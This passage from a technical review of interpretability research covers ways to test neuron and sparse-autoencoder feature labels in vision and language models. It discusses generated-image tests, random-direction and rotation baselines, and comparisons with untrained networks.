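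The language-model methods did no better than the simpler ones, even though MAIA took about 255 hours to label a ResNet-50 layer and CLIP-Dissect took five minutes. *Beyond Top Activations* attributes this to inconsistent results and to the focus on strongly activating images, which leads to overly specific labels. MAIA sometimes gave the best label for a neuron, but at other times it returned "Undetermined Selectivity". The paper suggests that such methods might do better on SAE features, for which the top examples may be a better guide.

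Raters agreed only a little more than chance would predict. Their agreement score was 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for ViT-B-16, where 1 is perfect agreement. Three of the researchers scored 0.77 when they rated images, so better raters would help. The program SigLIP alone was as accurate as about 800 human ratings per label, so human ratings without SigLIP are worth paying for only if there are more than that.

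The best method's average correlation is about 0.2, which accounts for only 4% of the variation in activation. This is partly because no single concept can describe some neurons, such as one in ResNet-50 that is active on both trains and invertebrates. But several neurons in ViT-B-16 had labels with correlations above 0.5, including one that seems to be active only on Alpine ibexes and mountain goats.

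## Testing a label on new inputs

If the label "dog" is right, the neuron should also respond to dogs in pictures the network hasn't seen. A researcher can test this by making new pictures of dogs and checking whether the neuron is active on them, and whether its activity falls when the dogs are removed. A label that fits every top-activating example can still fail this test, because the researcher chooses the new pictures for whether they contain dogs rather than for how strongly they activate the neuron.

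With text, the first half of the test is easy. Huang and colleagues had a language model write phrases that fit GPT-4's labels, and only 64% of the phrases activated the neuron. *SAGE* (2025) uses such tests to improve labels for SAE features. One language model writes texts to test a label, another examines the feature's activations on them, and the program revises the label until it accepts one. With images, the test needs a program that can draw what the label describes.

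### CoSy

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, use a text-to-image model for this. Their test has three steps:

1. Put the label into a prompt and generate 50 images. For networks that recognize objects, the prompt is "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the label.
2. Run these images through the network, along with a control set of ordinary photographs, and record the unit's average activation on each image.
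3. Compare the two sets of activations.

The first of two scores is the AUC from INVERT, here the share of pairs in which the generated image activates the unit more than the control photograph. The second is the mean activation difference, or MAD:

$$\mathrm{MAD} = \frac{\bar a_{\text{generated}} - \bar a_{\text{control}}}{s_{\text{control}}},$$

where $\bar a$ is the average activation on a set of images and $s_{\text{control}}$ is the standard deviation on the control set. A MAD of 2 means that the generated images activate the unit, on average, two standard deviations more than the control photographs do. Unlike the AUC, it has no upper limit.

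Kopf and colleagues tested whether units respond to generated images simply because they look artificial, using 50 output neurons in each of four ImageNet classifiers. Generated images of the correct class had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, while those of randomly chosen classes had 0.44 to 0.49, close to chance. So an artificial look does not raise the score by itself, at least for output neurons.

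They then compared three labeling methods on 50 random neurons from a late layer of each of six networks. The table shows the average AUC.

| Network and training data | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
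| DenseNet161, Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet50, Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

INVERT had the highest AUC in four networks and tied with CLIP-Dissect in a fifth, but it chooses its labels by their AUC, which gives it an advantage. CLIP-Dissect had the best MAD in five of the six networks. MILAN did little better than guessing.

The ranking of the top two methods, INVERT and CLIP-Dissect, also depends on which words they can choose as labels. Kopf and colleagues added the names of the networks' classes to the vocabularies. Zaigrajew and colleagues repeated the comparison without these additions, using 100 neurons per network. For the ResNet50 trained on Places365, a dataset of scene images, INVERT's AUC was now 0.84 and CLIP-Dissect's was 0.89. INVERT could choose only from ImageNet's object classes, so it could not name most scenes.

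MILAN's low scores are harder to interpret because its labels include "white areas", "similar patterns" and "nothing", which an image generator can hardly draw. Kopf and colleagues reply that a label should be understandable anyway, so the difficulty partly reflects the label's quality. That is fair for "nothing", but people easily understand "white areas". The same problem affects early layers, where units tend to respond to simple patterns and all the methods scored lower. A low score there may mean that the label is wrong or that the generator drew it badly.

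### Discarding, revising and splitting labels

CoSy scores finished labels. Three methods from 2026 make testing part of the labeling itself.

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, use generated images to discard bad labels. Their method, SIEVE, works as follows:

1. **Select.** Keep a neuron only if the 99th percentile of its activations is more than ten times the median, which suggests a clear preference. Take its top 20 images.
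2. **Hypothesize.** Crop each image to the most active region and group similar crops. For each group, use CLIP to pick the two best-fitting concepts from a list.
3. **Verify.** Generate images of each concept and compute the *activation rate*, the share of them on which the neuron exceeds its top-1% threshold from the probe dataset. Discard concepts whose rate is below the average.

For one neuron in a ResNet-18, the labels "small round beards" and "curly dense coat" seemed equally plausible from the top images. In the test, the activation rate was 26% for the first and 98% for the second.

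In the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, SIEVE's labels had an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect. However, SIEVE's average excludes the worse labels, which its verification step discards, and doing this would raise any method's average. Without that step, SIEVE's rate was 73%, so almost half of its lead comes from discarding labels. Discarding them is still useful to someone who would rather have no label than a wrong one, but SIEVE's lead doesn't show that it finds much better labels.

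LINE, a method by Zaigrajew and colleagues, tries to improve a label. It starts with a scored list of ten ImageNet class names, five that score well for the neuron and five chosen at random. In each of ten rounds, a small Llama model uses the list to propose a new concept, and an image generator makes five pictures of it. The concept's score is the neuron's average activation on those pictures. After the ten rounds, the model also proposes a summary of the three best concepts. The concept with the highest score becomes the label.

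For a neuron in a scene classifier, the best initial concepts were "pool table" (0.88) and "dumbbell" (0.72). The model then tried "flat surface", which scored 0.11, and "weightlifting", which scored 1.46 and became the label. Across all tested neurons, about a quarter of the final labels were new concepts like this one.

Zaigrajew and colleagues tested 100 neurons in each of six networks. They used CoSy's scores and measured the correlation between each neuron's activations on ordinary photos and SigLIP's estimate of how well the neuron's label fits each photo.

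| Method | Average AUC on generated images | Average correlation on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| LINE, best starting concept only | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 0.024 |
| DnD | 0.76 | 0.041 |

LINE and CoSy both use Stable Diffusion XL, so LINE could have an advantage from choosing labels that this generator draws well. With a different generator, LINE's AUC fell to 0.93, so the shared generator explains only a small part of its lead. A bigger concern is that all the new proposals together raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.95 but left the correlation almost unchanged. The revised labels are better at producing pictures that activate the neuron, but hardly any better at predicting its activity on ordinary photographs.

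A single label cannot describe a polysemantic neuron, however often a program revises it. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each neuron in a language model several labels. GPT-4o first describes the texts that strongly activate the neuron, then splits the description into separate conditions, such as "activates on the symbol #". The program groups similar conditions and uses the most central one in each group as the initial label. GPT-4o then rewrites each label in up to five rounds, producing eight versions per round. The rewriting is guided by how well a simulator predicts the neuron's activations on held-out texts from each version.

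NeuronScope was tested on 2,400 neurons, the 200 most frequently active ones in each of four layers of three models. The average number of groups per neuron ranged from 2.2 to 5.5, depending on the layer and model. The average correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.05 to 0.10 higher with the rewriting step than without it, for example 0.51 instead of 0.45 in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Some of this gain may be luck, because the program picks the best of up to 40 versions by the same kind of score that measures the gain. The only comparison with an earlier method is a set of example labels.

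NeuronScope revises labels using only existing texts, which leaves some questions open. One neuron received three labels: the name "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for an institution, and any town in the world. The third label includes the other two. Testing the neuron on a few sentences about obscure villages in Kenya would show whether the third label is too broad.

### Removing the concept

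A generated picture of a volcano also contains smoke, rock and sky, and the unit may be responding to any of these. Removing the volcano from a photograph and leaving the rest unchanged is a more specific test. Zaigrajew and colleagues did this by prompting an image-editing model to remove the object named in the label. When the model removed a volcano from one photograph and a steam train from another, the activations of the neurons with those labels fell almost to zero.

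Other edits left the object in the picture or changed something unrelated. The edited image could also have a different resolution from the original, which may lower the activation even if the label is wrong. Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that a person still has to inspect the edits. They show individual examples, so the results don't establish how often LINE's labels pass the test.

The editing model also has to fill in whatever was behind the object, and the unit may respond to what it adds. To address this, *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), which removes objects to study how models describe scenes, repeats the whole experiment with a second editing model of a different type. For unit labels, another useful control would be to remove a different object of about the same size. If the activation falls just as much, the original drop was not specific to the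 labeled object.

### Typical pictures

Generated images tend to show a concept in its most typical form. The dog neuron in the earlier example missed short-haired and distant dogs. CoSy's prompt asks for a close-up, so its test would leave out distant dogs and make the label look more accurate than it is.

Kopf and colleagues measured image similarity on a scale where 1 means identical. With the close-up prompt, images generated for the same class had an average similarity of 0.89 to each other, but only 0.72 to real photographs of that class. They also generated images of pugs, ladybugs and all the broader categories above them, up to "entity". Images for broad categories were no more varied than images for narrow ones, so fifty pictures of "an animal" may show only a small part of the animal kingdom.

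More varied prompts can help. In a study of monkey neurons, Lad and colleagues wrote prompts that kept the feature in the label but changed the objects, materials and scenes around it. LINE varies the camera angle and lighting, although these changes sometimes hid abstract concepts. Variation cannot help if the generator was trained on very few images of the kind the network works with. On a network trained on satellite images, SIEVE's activation rate was 75%, compared with 84% on one trained on ordinary scenes, and the generated pictures looked quite different from real aerial views.

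### The bias towards narrow labels

Even perfect pictures of the labeled concept cannot show what else activates the unit. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 on dogs, 6 on other animals and 0 on everything else. The control set has 100 photos of dogs, 300 of other animals and 600 without animals. About a quarter of the pictures generated for the label "animal" show dogs.

| Measure | "Dog" | "Animal" |
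|---|---|---|
| Average activation on generated images | 10 | 7 |
| AUC, counting ties as half | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Activation rate, counting anything above 0 as active | 100% | 100% |
| P(concept \| active) in the control set | 25% | 100% |

"Animal" describes exactly when the unit is active, but "dog" scores higher on the first two measures and the same on the third. LINE, which maximizes the average activation, would choose "dog". Removing the dog from the picture would not reveal the mistake either, because the activation falls to zero.

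Something similar may have happened with the "weightlifting" neuron. Once that concept had the highest score, LINE kept proposing related ones, such as "iron" and "heavy bar", and missed pool tables, which also activated the neuron. When Zaigrajew and colleagues combined the three best concepts into one label, the average correlation on photographs rose from 0.057 to 0.097 for a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. This suggests that the single-concept labels were incomplete.

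The bias is partly a side effect of using measures that tolerate unmarked examples of a concept. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that the control photographs may contain such examples. A measure such as IoU would count the unit's activity on those photographs as errors. AUC and MAD are much less affected, which makes them practical for generated images. But for the same reason, they barely change when a label covers only half of what it should, and both fail the missing-labels test.

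### What a complete test would add

A test with negative examples can still miss that a label is too narrow. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) instructs a language model to write sentences that should activate a feature and neutral sentences, on a completely unrelated topic, that should not. If a feature is active on all animals but has the label "dog", it will be active on the sentences about dogs and inactive on neutral sentences about tax law. The label then passes, although a sentence about cats would have shown that it is too narrow.

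The most informative negative examples are close to the concept but outside it. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) writes 24 tests for each label by default, including edge cases and adversarial cases, and aims for at least 80% accuracy. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) instead looks for existing images that resemble a unit's top examples but barely activate it, and asks a model what the top examples have that these lack. This helps avoid labels that are too broad, such as "dog" for a unit that responds only to dogs with collars.

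Testing whether a label is too narrow also requires inputs chosen without regard to the label. For language models, *From Input to Output* (2026) puts every token in the vocabulary into short templates, such as "The" followed by the token, and records which tokens activate the feature. This would find inputs that the label leaves out, such as the cats. It could still miss a feature that needs a longer context, so the program can change the templates based on earlier results.

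Image networks have no such list of all possible inputs, but researchers can use ordinary photographs that activate the unit. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring P(active | concept) on generated inputs and P(concept | active) on existing ones, then combining the two into an F1 score, as Huang and colleagues did for text. In the example above, "dog" would score 100% on the first measure and 25% on the second, for an F1 of 0.40, while "animal" would have an F1 of 1. As an alternative, they suggest having a second model mark the concept in every image, including the control photographs, so that researchers can use measures that penalize narrow labels.

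## Do random directions look as interpretable?

A label can pass every test on new inputs even if the unit has no special role in the network. A layer with 256 neurons gives 256 activations for an input, and any weighted sum of them, called a direction, is also a unit. Suppose researchers find fitting labels for 60% of the neurons, but also for 60% of randomly chosen directions. The neuron labels may still be correct, but they are no evidence that the network uses single neurons to represent concepts, because labeling other directions could have produced a different, equally convincing list.

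To draw a random direction, a researcher picks a weight for each neuron from a normal distribution, then rescales the weights so their squares add up to 1. With 256 neurons, a typical weight is about 1/16.

If each concept has its own neuron, random directions should be hard to label. Suppose a layer has 256 neurons, and a lamp raises one neuron's activation by ten standard deviations while the other 255 vary independently of lamps and of each other. In a random direction that gives the lamp neuron a weight of 1/16, a lamp raises the weighted sum of activations by only about 0.6 standard deviations. If the top 0.5% of inputs count as active, the lamp neuron is active on nearly all of the lamps, but the random direction is active on only about 2.5% of them.

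### Rows of similar pictures

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that random directions looked as interpretable as single units. They collected the images that most strongly activated single units and random directions, first in a network that classifies handwritten digits and then in AlexNet, using images the networks had not been trained on. If $\phi(\mathbf{x})$ is the list of a layer's activations for image $\mathbf{x}$, the images that most strongly activate a direction $\mathbf{v}$ are those with the highest $\mathbf{v} \cdot \phi(\mathbf{x})$.

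Szegedy and colleagues judged the results by eye. For the digit network, the paper shows four captioned rows of images for units and four for random directions. One unit's images are 2s and 6s, and the caption describes a diagonal straight stroke. One random direction's images are all 2s, and the caption describes a lower left loop. In AlexNet, the images for each unit or random direction also seemed to share a theme. They concluded that single units are no better than random directions for studying what a layer represents, and suggested that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole.

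The paper reports no counts, independent raters or comparison with randomly drawn images. With only ten kinds of digit, the top images for almost any direction will look alike, because similar images produce similar activations. The rows therefore show that a theme in the top images does not distinguish a unit from a random direction. They are much weaker evidence that units and random directions are equally interpretable, because they include only the top images. Raters later judged top-activating sentences for BERT neurons and random directions without knowing which were which, and they also found patterns about equally often in both.

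### Rotating a layer

Bau and colleagues tested the claim with network dissection, which uses the whole probe dataset. If most directions in a layer match some concept, replacing the units with random directions should change which concepts appear but not how many. If training lines concepts up with single units, the number should fall. They used the 256 channels of conv5 in an AlexNet trained on scenes:

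1. At each position in the activation map, treat the 256 activations as one list, $f(\mathbf{x})$.
2. Draw a random orthogonal matrix $Q$ with 256 rows. Each row is a random direction of length 1, and all the rows are perpendicular to each other.
3. Compute $Qf(\mathbf{x})$. This gives 256 new channels, each a weighted sum of the old ones.
4. Run network dissection on the new channels and count the unique detectors (different concepts, not channels).

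The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. The number of detectors fell gradually as the rotation increased from none ($\alpha = 0$) to full ($\alpha = 1$), using fractional powers $Q^\alpha$ for the partial rotations.

The rotation loses no information. If $g$ is the rest of the network, a new network can undo the rotation first and then continue as before:

$$g'(\mathbf{r}) = g(Q^\top \mathbf{r}), \qquad \text{so} \qquad g'(Qf(\mathbf{x})) = g(f(\mathbf{x})).$$

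In the longer version of the work, Zhou and colleagues also checked whether a network can learn to use rotated activations. They froze the convolutional layers of an AlexNet with an accuracy of 50.3% and retrained the later layers from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9% without rotation and 51.7% with it. They then repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects. The number of detectors fell in both, and fell more in the scene network, which started with more.

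This is good evidence that conv5 units match Broden's concepts better than random directions do. But a fifth of the unique detectors remained after the rotation, so passing the 0.04 cutoff does not by itself show that a direction is special. We also can't tell from the number of unique detectors how many channels lost their labels. If the rotated channels mostly matched the same few colors and textures, that number would fall even if many channels still passed the cutoff.

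### Why the activation function matters

*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown et al., 2022) suggests a reason why single units might be special. Many networks apply a function called ReLU to each unit, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. If two units have the values 3 and −1, ReLU turns them into 3 and 0. But if the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees in one direction, the values become about 2.8 and 1.4. ReLU leaves both unchanged, and rotating them back gives 3 and −1 instead of 3 and 0, so the rotation changes what the network computes.

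More generally, the researchers asked for which invertible matrices $A$ there is a matrix $B$ such that

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(A\mathbf{x}) = B\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{x})$$

for every $\mathbf{x}$. The answer is only those that reorder the units and multiply each by a positive number. Later layers can fully compensate for such a change, but not for a random rotation before the ReLU. In a small image classifier, random rotations at this point cost significantly more accuracy than reordering and rescaling, even after the researchers retrained the later layers. Zhou and colleagues had rotated the activations after the ReLU, where the next layer can simply undo the rotation.

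Without an activation function, any invertible matrix works, so the mathematics gives no reason to prefer single units. Godfrey and colleagues therefore repeated the rotation experiment on three networks trained on ImageNet, and measured the share of units that network dissection counts as interpretable:

- In an ordinary ResNet-50, with a ReLU at the end of each block of layers, the share fell with rotation.
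- In a ResNet-50 without that ReLU, it stayed about the same.
- In a ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no activation function there, it rose.

The first result shows that rotation does more than reduce the variety of concepts, at least in ResNet-50. The other two results support the explanation less well than they seem to. Both networks without the ReLU had far fewer interpretable units in any basis, so rotation could not reduce the number by much. The explanation also predicts that rotation would have no effect in ConvNeXt, but it increased the number of interpretable units. Something other than the activation function must have made ConvNeXt's single units harder to match with concepts than random directions.

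### How both results can be right

The studies that found no difference between units and random directions used other layers or other measures:

| Units compared with random directions | Measure | Did the units do better? |
|---|---|---|
| High-level units in AlexNet | Themes in the top images, judged by eye | No |
| BERT's last layer | Patterns in the top sentences, judged by raters | No |
| AlexNet conv5, with ReLU | Number of concepts with an IoU above 0.04 | Yes |
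| ResNet-50 blocks with a final ReLU | Share of units with an IoU above 0.04 | Yes |
| ResNet-50 blocks without a final ReLU | Share of units with an IoU above 0.04 | No |

BERT applies no ReLU or similar activation function to the output of its last layer, which can help explain the BERT result. Language models have a *residual stream*, a list of numbers for each token that every layer takes as input and adds to. No activation function acts directly on the residual stream either, and Huben and colleagues found that its single dimensions were no easier to label than random directions.

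This cannot explain the disagreement about AlexNet, which uses ReLU. Szegedy and colleagues mention only "high level units" without naming the layer, so they may have looked at a different layer from Bau and colleagues. The difference in measure probably matters more. The top images for almost any direction can resemble each other, but a high IoU also requires the direction to be active on the concept in the rest of the dataset and inactive elsewhere. A direction can therefore pass one test and do poorly on the other. For example, the weighted sum's top patches looked like heads, but it overlapped less with heads than the best single unit did. Raters could help separate the two explanations by judging the top images of rotated and unrotated conv5 channels without knowing which were which.

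### SAE features and random directions

SAEs are meant to find directions that are easier to interpret than neurons, so random directions are a natural baseline for SAE features too. Huben and colleagues scored 150 SAE features from the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and 150 of each of four other kinds of unit: single dimensions, random directions, *principal components* (the directions along which activations vary most) and *independent components* (directions whose activations are as far from normally distributed as possible). GPT-4 wrote a label for each unit, and the researchers scored the label by simulation with top-and-random sampling.

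SAE features had much higher average scores in the early layers. By layer 4, independent components scored about as well, and in the last layer SAE features had almost no advantage. Huben and colleagues suggest that later features may be more complex, or easier to describe by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 was not given. The averages also include some poor labels. The first five features in the layer 1 dictionary, which were not chosen for interpretability, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

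The comparison could favor SAE features because they are inactive on most tokens, while a principal component is active on every token on one side of zero. Huben and colleagues therefore repeated it with principal and independent components, counting only the most active ones on each token and matching their number to the average number of active SAE features. The difference in sparsity explained only a small part of the SAE features' advantage.

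Paulo and colleagues used a more thorough baseline, an untrained SAE with 131,072 random directions. They counted only the 50 most active features on each token. The table shows the median accuracy in fuzzing (judging marked tokens) and detection (judging whole texts).

| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, Gemma 2 9B (131,000 features) | 76% | 74% |
| SAE features, Gemma 2 9B (16,000 features) | 73% | 70% |
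| Neurons, Gemma 2 9B (32 most active per token) | 62% | 59% |
| SAE features, Llama 3.1 8B (262,000 features) | 81% | 83% |
| Neurons, Llama 3.1 8B (32 most active per token) | 55% | 53% |
| SAE with random directions | 55% | 54% |
| Labels assigned at random | 51% | 51% |

The random directions scored only slightly better than labels assigned at random. This is consistent with the BERT result, because these tests use texts from the whole activation range and texts on which the unit is inactive. A theme that fits only the top examples therefore raises the score little.

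Paulo and colleagues also labeled features by their effect on the model's output. They increased a feature's activation while the model generated text, and measured how much that text helped another model predict the label. Trained features scored higher than random ones, especially with strong interventions.

### SAEs with random parts

In these comparisons, the baseline directions are entirely random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead made one part of an SAE random and trained the rest. SAE's *decoder* rebuilds the layer's activations by adding up the directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, each multiplied by its feature's activation. The *encoder* computes these feature activations:

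$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i).$$

Here $\sigma$ sets most features to zero, and the direction $\mathbf{e}_i$ determines what activates a feature. Each of the three baselines restricts either $\mathbf{d}_i$ or $\mathbf{e}_i$:

- **Frozen decoder.** Every $\mathbf{d}_i$ keeps its random starting value. The encoder is free to learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting value must stay at 0.8 or above. The encoder is again free to learn.
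- **Frozen encoder.** Every $\mathbf{e}_i$ keeps its random starting value, while the thresholds and the decoder are free to learn.

The researchers argue that if high scores showed that an SAE had found the model's real features, fully trained SAEs should do much better than these baselines. They trained several types of SAE on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B, using 500 million tokens of web text. The SAEs had 73,728 features for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama.

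To score labels, the paper sampled 200 features at random from each SAE. GPT-4o-mini wrote a label for each feature from up to 15 top-activating texts, and a second copy used the label to distinguish 50 texts that activated the feature from 50 that did not. In the paper's main comparison, average accuracy was 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. The soft-frozen version of BatchTopK, a common type of SAE, scored 0.88. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

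The researchers also used two tests that do not involve labels. In *sparse probing*, they picked the features that best distinguished texts with a concept, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it, and trained a classifier on them. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. In the second test, they edited the model by replacing some of the feature activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak. The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

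| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs. They suggest that baselines do well at probing because, among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with any concept by chance. But their main figures use the best baseline for each test: the frozen decoder for probing (0.69) and the soft-frozen decoder for editing (0.73). No single baseline comes close to the fully trained SAE on every test. When probes use five features, even the best baseline makes about a third more errors than the fully trained SAE.

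The editing score averages how often the target attribute changes and how often other attributes stay the same, so an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is barely above that. In layer 19 of Gemma, even the fully trained SAE scored 0.51, so this test can hardly show a difference between trained and frozen decoders there.

Across the layers, models and SAE types, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. Each comparison used only three training runs, so the remaining comparisons do not show that the SAEs were equally good.

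### Features that are known in advance

Nobody knows the right features in a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each example combined about 20 of the directions, and the SAEs had as many features as there were directions. A direction counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some SAE feature was above 0.8.

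When all directions were equally common, three of the four SAE types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 directions. BatchTopK, one of these three, found only three directions. The fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active on every example, found 99.9% of them. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%.

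An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well without finding the directions that produced them. But the 7% to 9% recovery rate overstates the failure, because the recovered directions were mostly common ones. At the frequencies used in the test, the most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all occurrences.

The researchers expect real models to be harder because their features are correlated. The artificial data may be harder in one respect, because its active features interfere more with each other. Random directions in 100 dimensions have a typical overlap of 0.1, so 20 active ones produce interference of about $0.1\sqrt{20}$, or 0.45, for a feature of strength 1. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, 160 random directions would produce about 0.26. TopK's success did not carry over to Gemma, where its frozen versions again scored close to the fully trained one.

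### What the baselines can still learn

The main objection to the study is that every baseline still trains part of the SAE. This matters especially for labels, because a label describes what activates a feature, and the encoder determines that. Both decoder baselines have a fully trained encoder, so their high label scores do not show that random directions are easy to label. The frozen encoder is closer to a random-direction baseline, and its label scores were much lower. The need for a trained encoder also explains how Paulo and colleagues could get a score near chance for a fully random SAE.

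The decoder baselines still support the narrower conclusion that a good label is not enough to justify treating a feature's decoder direction as the model's own direction for the concept, as people often do. With a frozen decoder, features can get good labels even though their decoder directions are random.

The soft-frozen decoder is only partly random, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows each direction to turn up to 37 degrees from its starting value. A direction can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature that was perpendicular to its starting value, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in Gemma typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given real feature has practically no chance of lying within the allowed range of any starting direction. Their calculation rules out close alignment, but partial alignment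 is still possible and may be enough for a good score.

The paper also reports probing and editing scores, but not label scores, for stricter limits. With a minimum similarity of 0.95, which still allows an overlap of 0.31 with a perpendicular feature, the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. The freedom to move therefore explains little of these two scores.

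The fully trained SAEs may also have needed more training. After 5% of training, one of them already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but most of its decoder directions were still close to their random starting values. Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the study by December 2026, but two papers are relevant. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that with limited computing power, an SAE's reconstruction can seem finished while decoder directions from different training runs are hardly more alike than random ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) trained SAEs on a GPT-2 model with between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. With more tokens, a larger share of features reappeared reliably across training runs, but the gains shrank and some features remained unstable. More training would probably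 widen the gap between the SAEs and the baselines, but it may not remove the problem.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. A label score based on equal numbers of active and inactive texts is lenient, so two SAEs that both score near 0.9 could differ more on a harder test. *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of models that predict clinical trial outcomes, used annotated attributes of the trials instead. For each attribute, it picked the best single unit on half the trials and tested it on the other half. The average F1 score was 0.40 for SAE features, 0.22 for random directions and 0.14 for neurons. SAE features matched 58 attributes with an F1 above 0.5, while random directions matched 19 and neurons 5.

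Random directions did much better when a classifier combined units to predict whether a trial would be completed. The classifier based on SAE features was only 1.8 percentage points more accurate than the one based on random directions, a difference that could be due to chance. As in the rotated AlexNet, the random directions seem to have kept most of the useful information, even though few matched an attribute on their own.

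## Do untrained networks yield labels too?

Untrained networks can yield correct labels too, because photographs and sentences have patterns of their own, and a network preserves some of them even if its weights are random. For example, a filter with random weights may respond more to green than to red, so "green" can be a correct label for it. Comparing a unit with random directions in the same trained network shows whether the unit is special, but not whether its label reflects learning. Researchers can check for this by labeling an untrained network of the same design. If its labels score just as well, a high score is not evidence that a unit reflects learning.

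### Image networks

Bau and colleagues included an AlexNet with random weights in their comparison of networks, but they show its detectors only in a bar chart and don't discuss them. They also examined snapshots of another AlexNet during training, and found that detectors for objects and parts began to appear in conv5 after about 10,000 steps. Each step used 256 photographs, so by then the network had processed about 2.6 million, slightly more than one pass through its training set.

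Zhou and colleagues report that some units started earlier, including one that detected snowy mountains by step 2,446 and two that detected roads before switching to cars and airplanes. Object labels in conv5 therefore seem to depend on training. Color labels are less convincing, because the search for logical formulas also returned lists of colors for untrained networks.

### Language models with random weights

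Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the test on SAE features. They used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model starts by looking up a fixed list of numbers for each token, the token's *embedding*. The researchers compared five versions of each model:

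| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | All weights |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | All weights except those that represent tokens at the input and output |
| Step 0 | All weights, as they were before training began |
| Control | The input: every occurrence of a token gets new random numbers, while the weights are the trained ones |

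The re-randomized weights had the same mean and variance as the trained weights they replaced. The SAE was always fully trained in this experiment, whereas Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and made part of the SAE random.

The researchers trained each SAE on 100 million tokens of text. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions and kept the 32 most active features on each token. The researchers drew 100 features at random from each SAE. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters labeled these features and then used the labels for fuzzing, which the researchers scored by AUC.

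In the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest, the random versions scored relatively low, and the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as the models grew. The SAEs' reconstruction scores were also broadly similar for trained and random versions. The researchers retrained the SAEs for two of the models on a billion tokens and got similar results.

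The control is easy to beat, because no label could predict from the text what a feature does when its input is fresh noise. In the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, the marks in the texts gave away many of the answers. The control does make that explanation unlikely here, because it would probably have scored above chance too.

The label scores also did not distinguish good SAEs from bad ones. For the model with a billion parameters, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs with only twice as many features as dimensions and four active features per token. These SAEs reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the standard ones, yet their label scores were similar.

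### Why random layers keep sparse structure

One explanation is that text is already sparse and random layers preserve this. Only one of tens of thousands of possible tokens occupies each position, and most concepts are absent from most sentences. Suppose a layer's input is $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ lists how strongly each concept is present (mostly zeros) and the columns of $D$ are the concepts' directions. Multiplying by a weight matrix $W$ gives

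$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z}.$$

The directions have changed, but $\mathbf{z}$ is the same sparse list, so an SAE may still find the concepts. This argument applies whether or not $W$ comes from training.

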